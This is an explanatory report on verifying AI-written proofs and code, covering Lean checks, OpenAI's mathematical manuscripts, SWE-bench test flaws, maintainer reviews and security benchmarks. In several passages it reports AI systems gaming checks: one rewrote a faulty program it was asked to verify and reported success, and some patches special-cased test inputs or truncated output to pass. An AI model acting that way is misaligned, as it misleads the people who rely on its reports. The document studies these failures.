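In a 2026 study, Google DeepMind tried its research agent Aletheia on 700 conjectures that the database listed as open. Aletheia writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, so the first filter was an AI verifier rather than Lean. Human experts then assessed the outputs that passed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that they counted 13 problems as addressed, fewer than 2% of the 700. Five of the solutions appeared to be new, and Aletheia had found the other eight in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a later survey, counts four autonomous solutions rather than five.

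A Lean filter would have rejected any attempt with a false step, but the problems and attempts would first have had to be translated into Lean. The filter could not have found that eight "open" problems were already solved, since novelty is not part of a formal statement. It also could not have chosen between two readings of a problem.

Problem 728 shows the same limit in a case with a Lean proof. Aristotle produced the proof, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem recognized as solved autonomously by an AI system, with no earlier solution found. The problem's wording in the database was vague at the time, and it was unclear which interpretation Erdős had intended. Lean could confirm that the proof established one precise version, but people had to decide whether that version was a fair reading of the problem and search the literature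 for earlier solutions.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 raised the same questions on a much larger scale. It contained 722 manuscripts from an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results. Lean could check the logic of the minority of main results that came with a formal version. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) notes that passing this check does not establish that a result is new or that its question matters.

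The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify hypotheses, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean's kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign, so the faulty argument presumably had no complete Lean version. The kernel might not have caught the problems with hypotheses, because a formal statement can also leave out a hypothesis.

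Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field of number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those was verified in Lean. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OpenAI had done something similar in August, when it published results on ten open problems, each with a Lean proof.

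Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expected some errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, which were the majority. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, without which outsiders cannot tell how selective the release was.

Many of the manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other authors better than usual. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. If the expert who knows a question best cannot follow the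 paper, he will also struggle to say whether its theorem answers that question.

The model may have posed some of the questions itself. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected this because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specific problems. OpenAI did not comment. If the mathematicians are right, there is no earlier human statement to compare with the Lean version, and a reader can only check whether the manuscript and the Lean file agree.

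A formal proof may not match the paper it accompanies. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem may well be true, but the Lean check gives no assurance about the argument that mathematicians are trying to read.

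### Can reading the statement replace reading the proof?

Miranda thinks reading the formal statement can largely replace reading the proof, provided the reader also understands the definitions and assumptions behind the statement. He wrote an addendum after an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős in May 2026. The conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, fits in a sentence, but the counterexample uses advanced number theory, and Miranda admits that he does not understand the counterexample well enough to comment. He concludes that expert reading alone will not be enough as AI arguments become harder to follow.

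Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel, who work on formal methods, made the opposing case in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, published on the forum LessWrong in January 2026. They warn that people often define a concept wrongly and accidentally make the proof trivial. In one of their examples, an AI system had to verify a faulty sorting program. It rewrote the program without the fault, proved the new version correct and reported success. They also object that the statement of a theorem can be long even without its proof. *Human Peer Review over Proof Assistants*, a blog post that summarizes a conversation with Claude, quotes and extends their essay.

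FormalMATH's rejection rate and the concepts that GPT-5 defined as `True` both support their warning about definitions. Someone still has to look at a proof if nobody has checked the statement it proves, although Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, has said of his company's proofs that "nobody has to look at it". Harmonic's own system exposed an unchecked statement in the algebra textbook.

Aristotle's counterexample and the reversed product that Claude spotted show that AI systems can catch a wrong formalization, although the blog post claims that only a reader who understands the mathematics can. The post also calls formal verification of mathematics snake oil and would leave the work to human peer review. Finding enough referees could be hard. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts for OpenAI's manuscripts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

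Informal review also misses errors that formalization finds. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalize the paper in Lean. A day later, the formalization exposed gaps in two arguments that several independent AI reviews had missed. The model repaired the arguments and formalized nearly the whole paper in eight days. The reviewers were AI models, so the case is weaker evidence about human referees.

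Miranda claims that checking a translation takes much less work than checking a proof. Lee and colleagues found checking the statements slower than extracting and translating them, but this doesn't quite contradict Miranda, because they did not compare it with refereeing proofs. His case is strongest for a theorem like Grothendieck's, where five lines of Lean rest entirely on definitions that a community has already examined. It weakens with every new definition a reader has to approve, and it helps little when the original question was vague.

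The reader also has to find the right statement in the Lean files and know how it differs from the text. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a computer-science paper whose proofs came from AI agents, has a Lean repository that matches each numbered statement and proof step to the corresponding formal code. The repository also lists differences in form, such as explicit constants where the text gives only a rate of growth. The human author checked the main definitions and statements in Lean. A reader can start from that list, but it would omit any unfaithful formalization the author overlooked.

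## Running code against tests

Most code has no formal statement of what it should do. Its specification is usually a test suite, so a pass covers only the inputs someone chose to test.

The best-studied test suites belong to the benchmark SWE-bench. Each task pairs a real issue (a bug report or a request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the project's code from before the fix. The AI system writes a patch (a set of code changes), which counts as a solution if it passes tests that the system cannot see. Most of these tests come from the pull request that originally resolved the issue. One version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that software engineers selected from 1,699 in 2024. Another, SWE-bench Pro, is newer and harder, with 731 public tasks.

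### What the test harness does

The program that runs the tests, called the harness, first builds a clean environment. This is usually a container, an isolated copy of an operating system with the right version of the project and of every library it needs. Mistakes at this step can cause a correct patch to fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the operating system or the Python version.

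The harness then applies the patch and runs the project's own tests on it. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark independently, and its *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch AI instructs models in its prompt not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might reorganise the code sensibly but in a way that no longer fits the tests used to grade it.

The tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests, also called regression tests, pass on the original code and should keep passing. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in both groups.

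Finally, the harness reads the test log and records the result, which can also go wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, review 33 studies and audits of how researchers judge patches. One of them, an audit called UTBoost, found that correcting the program that reads the logs changed the recorded result for 64 patches on one version of SWE-bench and 79 on another. A much older harness for the programming language PHP used the patched copy of PHP to help judge that copy's own tests. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the name and outcome of every test together with the full log, so nobody mistakes a skipped test for a pass.

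### An edge case the suite misses

Suppose a function called `put_reversed` should write a list of values into another list in reverse order. A user reports that it writes them in their original order, and an AI system submits this new version:

```
def put_reversed(target, values):
    n = len(values)
    for i in range(n):
        target[n - 1 - i] = values[i]
```

The harness runs two tests:

```
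def test_reverses():         # fail-to-pass
    a = [1, 2, 3]
    put_reversed(a, [10, 20, 30])
    assert a == [30, 20, 10]

def test_single_value():     # pass-to-pass
    a = [1]
    put_reversed(a, [7])
    assert a == [7]
```

The old code turned `a` into [10, 20, 30], so the first test failed. It passes with the patch. The second test passes with either version, because a single value has no order to reverse. The harness records the issue as resolved.

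Suppose someone wants to reverse a list in place and calls `put_reversed(a, a)` with a = [1, 2, 3]. The first step of the loop overwrites the 3 in the last position with 1 before the function has read the 3. The result is [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1]. A third test that passes the same list as both arguments would reveal the fault, and copying the values before the loop starts would fix it.

Programmers often measure a test suite by its coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests execute. Here the two tests execute every line of the function, so coverage is 100% and does not reveal the fault.

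*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same fault in a real benchmark. A patch let users assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. It passed the official tests, which only assigned values from a separate list, but it failed when the values came from the same list.

### Stronger suites expose wrong code that had passed

Researchers find such false accepts by writing more tests and running them on patches that have already passed. An early example is EvalPlus (2023), which gave HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, about 80 times as many tests. A reference solution supplied the expected results. The extra tests exposed wrong solutions that the original suite had accepted.

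Patches to whole projects are harder to test because they also depend on shared data and on other parts of the code. Wu and colleagues report the results of a later audit, PatchDiff, which covered 877 patches that three AI systems had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the benchmark's selection of tests. When the auditors ran all the developers' tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. The auditors then generated tests to compare each patch with the developer's own fix, and 260 patches behaved differently, including 215 that had passed the developers' full suite.

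A patch that behaves differently from the developer's fix may still be correct. The auditors examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Issues often leave some behaviour unspecified, and then neither a test nor a careful reader can settle whether a patch is right. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) recounts a separate manual check of 251 patches from an agent based on GPT-4, which found that 12.75% had passed the tests but were wrong.

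*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to strengthen the test suites. The model wrote faulty variants of each developer's fix that still passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. Of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 best systems on SWE-bench Verified, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the strengthened suites. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

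In one Django task, the code had to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed a test that used a number as the password.

The results also support the warning about coverage. The first round of AI-written tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had yet executed raised that number only to 198, while adding the tests aimed at deliberate faults raised it to 251.

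Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They found that 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed edge cases. Most of the incomplete fixes look like they mainly needed more effort, since a patient programmer could think of trying a number as a password. Avoiding some of the logic errors may take more knowledge of the project.

In the most recent audit, by Yao and colleagues, an AI agent writes new tests for each patch. To write a test, the agent lists the requirements in the task description and looks for one that the patch may violate. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second agent then checks whether the task requires the tested behaviour, so that a patch doesn't fail merely for differing from the reference.

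The researchers applied this method to 4,487 passing patches on five benchmarks, three of which had been designed to avoid weak tests. The patches came from recent models, including GPT-5.6. The method refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%), which reduced the share of all attempts that counted as solved from 50.6% to 33.2%.

That standard is strict, because one failed test is enough to refute a patch, however rarely a user would meet the fault. An AI model also makes the final judgement about what the task requires. The rise from 7.8% to 19.8% to 34.4% across the three audits doesn't show that AI code is getting worse, because the audits covered different patches and benchmarks, and each later one involved a more thorough search. The number of false accepts found depends heavily on how thorough the search is.

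Searching this thoroughly is expensive, but patches for the same task often share a fault, so a cheaper version of the method reuses each new test on every other patch for that task. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the faults that the full method found, at 15.4% of the cost. A grader with many submissions for one task could reuse tests in the same way.

### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

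Even a very strong test suite checks only what the code does. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported a study of whether a project's maintainers would accept patches that pass its tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote the patches.

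The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI system had written it. METR told them to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include its own tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any.

Maintainers also disagree with one another, so METR needed a baseline. It submitted 47 of the human patches that had originally resolved the issues. The projects had merged all of them, but the maintainers accepted only 68% in this review. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

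On this adjusted scale, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. The adjusted gap depends on the baseline, and with only 47 human patches, chance could move the baseline by more than ten points either way. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

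The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch. Some patches did not resolve the issue or contained bugs. Others resolved it but broke something else in the project. The third reason was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. A better suite could in principle catch the first two kinds of fault, but functional tests are not designed to judge whether code is easy to read and maintain. A badly written patch that works is a false accept for a grader who must maintain the code for years, but perhaps not for one who needs a script once.

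The maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed to do the basic job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

METR also estimated how long a task can take a person before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate this figure, but less confident in the exact values, because most tasks in the benchmark are similar in length.

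METR does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems. The review was not fully realistic, because the issues were old, the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The study used one set-up to run the models on part of one benchmark. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the gap may be different for current systems. The scores from maintainers also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers the evidence for this weak.

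A smaller, earlier study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, had a similar result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks, but none of the 15 patches that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

### Tests that reject correct code

Suppose the hidden test suite for `put_reversed` also checked that the function returns the finished list. The user didn't ask for that in their report, so a correct patch could fail.

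OpenAI looked for flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified. It selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the task left open. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

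One task concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for its diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails on the import, before any test checks a diagram. In a task from SymPy, an algebra library, the developer's pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three even though the task description covers only one.

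The 59.4% corresponds to about 82 problems, so even if the other 362 problems in the benchmark were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%, partly because every task comes from a fix that maintainers had accepted. But a maintainer who merges a pull request checks that the tests suit that fix, and has no reason to ask whether a different fix would pass them too.

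OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it published an audit of SWE-bench Pro too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review counted 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the results as about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation.

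Some of the broken tasks have overly strict tests or descriptions that omit a requirement, but others have tests so weak that incomplete patches pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, so the 30% is not a rate of false rejects.

### Why the audits and METR can both be right

METR seems to have found the opposite. Its maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

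Much of the difference comes from which problems each group examined. OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed. Unfair tests make models fail, so they should be more common among these problems than in the benchmark as a whole. METR's 27 issues came from a pilot and a later check, and METR had not selected them for repeated failure. On an ordinary issue, a patch that fails is more likely to be wrong.

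The two groups also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for flaws that could make a correct solution fail, while METR's maintainers decided whether a particular patch deserved to be merged. If a patch failed an unfair test but was also wrong, OpenAI would count a flawed problem and METR would count a correct rejection. METR's sample of 27 issues is also very small. Even if METR had chosen them at random, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

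Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, provide direct evidence that overly strict tests are concentrated in the hardest tasks. They gave two AI models the description and tests of every task in SWE-bench Verified, and counted a task as too strict only if both models thought its tests would fail some reasonable fix. On tasks whose status was already known from human reviews and earlier results, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of all tasks in the benchmark, including 85% of those that none of the 30 best systems had solved and 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved.

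Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the flagged tests, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed. Some of these are probably still wrong, because looser tests also let more bad patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches for those tasks passed too. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of patches that were correct.

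SWE-bench Verified's tests thus accept many wrong patches and reject many correct ones. Strengthening the tests lowered the leading system's score by 16.6 points, and loosening them would raise top systems' scores by up to 12 points. The two errors might partly cancel in a benchmark average, but either one can mislead a grader who has to decide about a single patch.

Adding tests to catch incorrect code can also cause correct code to be rejected. When Yu and colleagues inspected their strengthened test suites, they found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the developer's own fix. They loosened or deleted those tests before reporting their results.

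### When nobody has written the tests

Benchmarks come with tests that developers wrote for a known fix. A grader with new code often has no tests and may ask an AI system to write them. The usual check is whether the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on a correct version. The first version of the `put_reversed` suite would pass this check, although it accepts a wrong patch.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, set a higher standard by testing whether an AI-written suite accepts correct patches and rejects incorrect ones. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. According to Wu and colleagues, the best set-up wrote suites that reproduced the fault and its fix on 59% of tasks, but only 9% of tasks had suites that also sorted every sampled patch correctly. A single misjudged patch counts as a failure, so the 9% figure looks worse than the average suite's accuracy would.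 The figure also reflects some labelling mistakes, because the benchmarks' own tests determined which patches counted as correct.

Wu and colleagues describe another study in which researchers used AI-written tests to filter AI-written patches. Only 47.8% of the patches that passed were correct by the benchmark's standard, and the filter rejected four fifths of the correct patches. Such a filter would leave reviewers with many incorrect patches and few of the correct ones, though newer models may write better tests.

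### Hidden tests

Many developers train coding models by rewarding solutions that pass tests. This also rewards exploits, as it does with proofs in Lean. A patch to `put_reversed` could check whether the input is [10, 20, 30] and, if so, write [30, 20, 10]. It would pass the first test but be useless for any other list.

Yao and colleagues found a patch of this kind for a task involving compressed snapshots of a program's memory. The official test checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another. The patch passed by cutting off the end of the file, so no program could decompress it properly. A test that decompressed the result would have caught this.

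The standard defence is to hide the tests and their results until the system has submitted its final patch, so that it cannot write special cases for them. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why a pass on visible tests is weaker evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o wrote patches for 449 tasks and could use AI-written tests to improve them. Of the first patches that passed the visible tests, 50 of Claude's 229 (22%) and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 (33%) failed the hidden ones.

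The models then revised their patches using the visible tests. After revision, 22 more patches from each model passed those tests, but only eight more of Claude's and nine more of GPT-4o's also passed the hidden tests. Among patches that passed the visible tests, the share that failed the hidden ones rose to 25% for Claude and 36% for GPT-4o, so a visible pass became a slightly less reliable sign of a good patch.

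Tests also have to stay hidden from the model, and those in public benchmarks often don't. SWE-bench uses public projects, whose code and release notes may be in a model's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, so they unfairly rejected honest solutions that lacked it. GPT-5.2 passed, and its reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django.

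A grader can avoid this problem by writing new tests after the patch is finished. But the new tests still have to check for the right things. Tests that check whether the code works, without trying to exploit it, will usually miss its security flaws, even if the grader keeps the tests hidden.

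## Insecure code that passes its tests

Functional tests check that code does what somebody asked for, so they mostly use inputs the code is supposed to handle. Attackers choose other inputs. A developer testing an import feature will try an ordinary file and perhaps a damaged one, but seldom a file built to take over the server. A security test covers that case by attacking the running code and checking whether the attack works.

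### One line in a settings importer

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, describe a case in which the code's security depended on a single line. The AI model Kimi K3 had to rewrite a missing file in a Java program that stores settings. The file exports the settings as a ZIP archive and imports such archives. The archive's entries are in YAML, a plain text format in which `timeout: 30` sets `timeout` to 30. The specification required the importer to turn each entry into names and values, but left the parsing details to the programmer.

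Kimi K3 parsed each entry like this:

```
new Yaml().load(text)
```

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol built the parser with a `SafeConstructor`, in essence like this:

```
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text)
```

Both versions turn `timeout: 30` into the same setting. They differ when an entry contains a YAML tag, which names a type of object. By default, this parser creates whatever Java object the tag names, so an entry tagged `!!java.io.FileWriter` can make the server create a file, but `SafeConstructor` rejects such tags.

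Kimi K3's code passed all 14 hidden functional tests, because none of them depended on how the parser treats tags. It failed all four security tests. Three of those tests uploaded archives whose tags created a file on the server, and the fourth made the server contact an address the testers controlled. The code that used `SafeConstructor` passed all 18 tests.

Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug that would have reported a corrupt archive as a successful but empty import. But none of the checks used hostile input. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 chose the same default parser and failed the same four security tests.

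### How LSCBench tests its own tests

The importer is one of 150 scenarios in LSCBench, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in October 2026. Each scenario starts from a real program with a known vulnerability and a fix for it. The vulnerabilities in 115 scenarios come from public records, and five security experts built the other 35 scenarios from flaws in their companies' Java code. The scenarios cover seven programming languages and 24 kinds of weakness.

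Each scenario yields three tasks, for a total of 450. The AI system has to fill in missing functions, rewrite whole files, or rebuild a larger part of the project, typically about 2,500 lines. The specifications describe only what the code should do and contain no security advice.

Every scenario has two hidden test suites, with an average of 11 functional tests and 7 security tests. To validate them, the team checked that the vulnerable program passed the functional suite and failed the security suite, and that the fixed program passed both. A functional suite that meets this standard cannot detect the vulnerability, so detecting it depends on the security suite.

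Many of the security tests that came with the public vulnerabilities were unusable. They searched the source code for a keyword or an error message instead of attacking the program, so a vulnerable program could pass if someone added the right words in a comment. The experts rewrote the tests with the help of an AI agent. As a further check, the team pasted each fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how it runs, and dropped any task whose security tests then passed.

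The team also submitted solutions with nothing filled in, since a program that does nothing is hard to attack. In eight of 762 trial tasks, such a submission passed a suite, usually because the service could not start, so no attack could succeed. The team removed those scenarios. For the same reason, the benchmark's main score counts only solutions that pass both suites.

### Most of the working code was insecure

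Wu and colleagues gave six models one attempt at each task, without internet access. Each model passed the functional suite on between 73.6% and 91.3% of tasks, and passed both suites on between 16.4% and 25.1%.

Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score. It passed the functional tests on 410 tasks, but 297 of those solutions (72%) failed the security tests. Kimi K3 had the highest functional score and the lowest combined score. Of its 411 working solutions, 337 (82%) failed the security tests. A grader using only functional tests would have accepted mostly vulnerable code from every model and ranked the least secure model first.

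A model's success on one version of a scenario is a weak predictor of its success on the others. Claude Fable 5 wrote working, secure code for all three versions of only 12% of the scenarios. Between them, the six models securely solved 198 of the 450 tasks, far more than any single model did. Collecting solutions from several models could therefore help, but only if the grader can tell which solution is secure.

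An earlier benchmark, SusVibes, had a similar result. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built its 186 tasks from open-source Python projects in which a human programmer had once introduced a vulnerability. The system with the best functional score, Claude 4 Sonnet running in the SWE-agent framework, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure.

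One SusVibes task involves password checking in Django, a web framework. A login attempt on an account with no usable password should fail. The secure version still performs a dummy password check, so that the failure takes about as long as any other. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately. It gave the correct answer, so it would pass a functional test that checks only the answer, but an attacker who timed failed logins could work out which usernames exist.

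SusVibes also offers some evidence that models that program better do not necessarily write more secure code. Gemini 3 Pro solved many more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on the tasks that all four compared models solved, 21.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These subsets are small, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

### Why these rates do not describe ordinary code

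Both benchmarks consist of tasks where a vulnerability once occurred. Wu and colleagues also favoured difficult cases by ranking the public vulnerabilities by project size and fix size, then selecting from the top. Most programming tasks give an attacker fewer opportunities. If one task in 20 carried this kind of risk, and a model's working code was insecure in 72% of those cases, fewer than 4% of all its working solutions would be insecure. The one in 20 is only an illustration, and the true share will be much higher for a payment service than for a script that plots a graph.

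Experts in Wu and colleagues' study examined 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's public code from memory, including its vulnerability. Such copying would happen less often in a new program with no public original.

The specifications could also have steered models towards insecure designs, because a language model drafted them from the vulnerable code. The five experts and a second AI agent, which used the same model, then rewrote any clause that required the vulnerable version. Only one expert was responsible for each scenario, but when a second expert independently reviewed 30 tasks, the two agreed on more than 93% of them.

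The benchmarks may underestimate the problem in one respect. The security tests in LSCBench target the vulnerability that once existed in each program. A solution that passes them could contain a different vulnerability.

### Models add local checks but miss unstated rules

Wu and colleagues grouped the 24 kinds of weakness into eight families. The table gives the results for all six models combined.

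| Weakness family | What goes wrong | Scenarios | Passed functional tests | Passed both suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program uses memory it should not touch | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | A user reaches or uploads a forbidden file | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection | The program treats a user's input as a command or code | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Imported data creates dangerous objects, as in the YAML case | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
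| Access control | A user does something that only others may do | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | The program accepts malformed or excessive input | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | An attacker makes the server fetch something for them | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | The program reveals data it should withhold | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

A task from libheif, an image-file library, shows why models do best on memory-safety tasks. The missing code had to follow references from one image to another. The vulnerable original took the first reference in a list without checking whether the list was empty. Five of the six models handled the empty list. The record of Qwen3.8-Max's work contains no discussion of that case, but its loop stopped at an empty list because that is the natural way to write such a loop. GPT-5.6 Sol left out the check, as the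 original had, and its program crashed on malformed images.

In a request-forgery task, the most natural way to write the code was insecure. LocalAI is a program for running AI models on one's own server, and users can install a model by giving the program an address. If the address begins with `file://`, the server reads a file from its own disk. All six models tested wrote code that would read any file on that disk. GPT-5.6 Sol's version passed all 12 functional tests but failed all 11 security tests, one of which retrieved the server's list of user accounts. A single check that the file is inside the models folder would fix the flaw, but the specification did not include the rule that users may read only that folder.

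The models failed in a similar way on syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. One of its settings is the password for a signing key. According to the specification, the group of settings that includes the password appears in syft's reports, which users often publish. The specification left open how to label the individual fields. All six models labelled the password like the neighbouring fields, so the reports contained it. Claude Fable 5 ran the program, saw the settings in the report and described this as intended. The fix changes two labels to keep the key and the password out of the reports.

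Wu and colleagues conclude that models include protections that are part of writing code well, such as checking the bounds of a list, but miss rules that can't be inferred from the code. Someone has to decide which files a user may read or which settings are secret, based on who will use the program and where. It is fair to say in the models' defence that they did what the specification asked, but a grader who has to approve the code must still deal with a leaked password.

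The pattern is clearer at the bottom of the table than at the top. Only one of 144 attempts at the information-exposure tasks passed both suites, although these attempts cover just eight projects. Even in the best family, more than half of the working solutions were insecure, so models often leave out local checks too. The families are also broad, so results can vary within them. Models avoided operating-system command injection in 34.7% of attempts, but code injection in only 4.9%.

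### What a security reminder changes

Perhaps the models can write secure code but don't unless asked. To test this, Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with one sentence added to every task, asking for code that was secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

GPT-5.6 Sol passed both suites on 46.2% of tasks, up from 24.7%. GLM-5.3 improved from 21.3% to 38.2% and Qwen3.8-Max from 22.0% to 37.6%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved only from 18.0% to 19.1%. Functional scores changed by at most 3.2 percentage points. For three of the four models, then, a large part of the problem was that nobody had mentioned security.

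The reminder takes almost no effort to add and is clearly worth including, but passing the functional tests still doesn't show that code is secure. About 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were insecure even with the reminder. The three models that improved passed both test suites on about half of the tasks in deserialization, path handling and memory safety. They still failed nearly all the tasks on request forgery and information exposure, and a general request for security does not specify which data is secret.

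More specific advice helped less in SusVibes, whose main runs already included a general reminder. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness each task involved, the share of solutions that worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share that worked fell slightly. In another run, the model first had to choose the relevant weaknesses from a list. It chose about seven per task, though usually only one was relevant, and often still missed the right one. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, so current models may respond differently to the hints.

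### Vulnerable code as a template

AI systems often add code to projects that already have vulnerabilities. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested whether the new code copies them. They created 20 pairs of tasks from five projects in C and C++, languages in which memory errors are common. The two tasks in each pair were identical, except that similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure in one and mostly insecure in the other.

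One pair came from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The missing code had to build a file path, and a neighbouring file did nearly the same job. GPT-5.6 Sol checked that the path would fit in the available memory when the neighbouring file did so. When the researchers removed the check from that file, the model left it out too, and a known attack succeeded.

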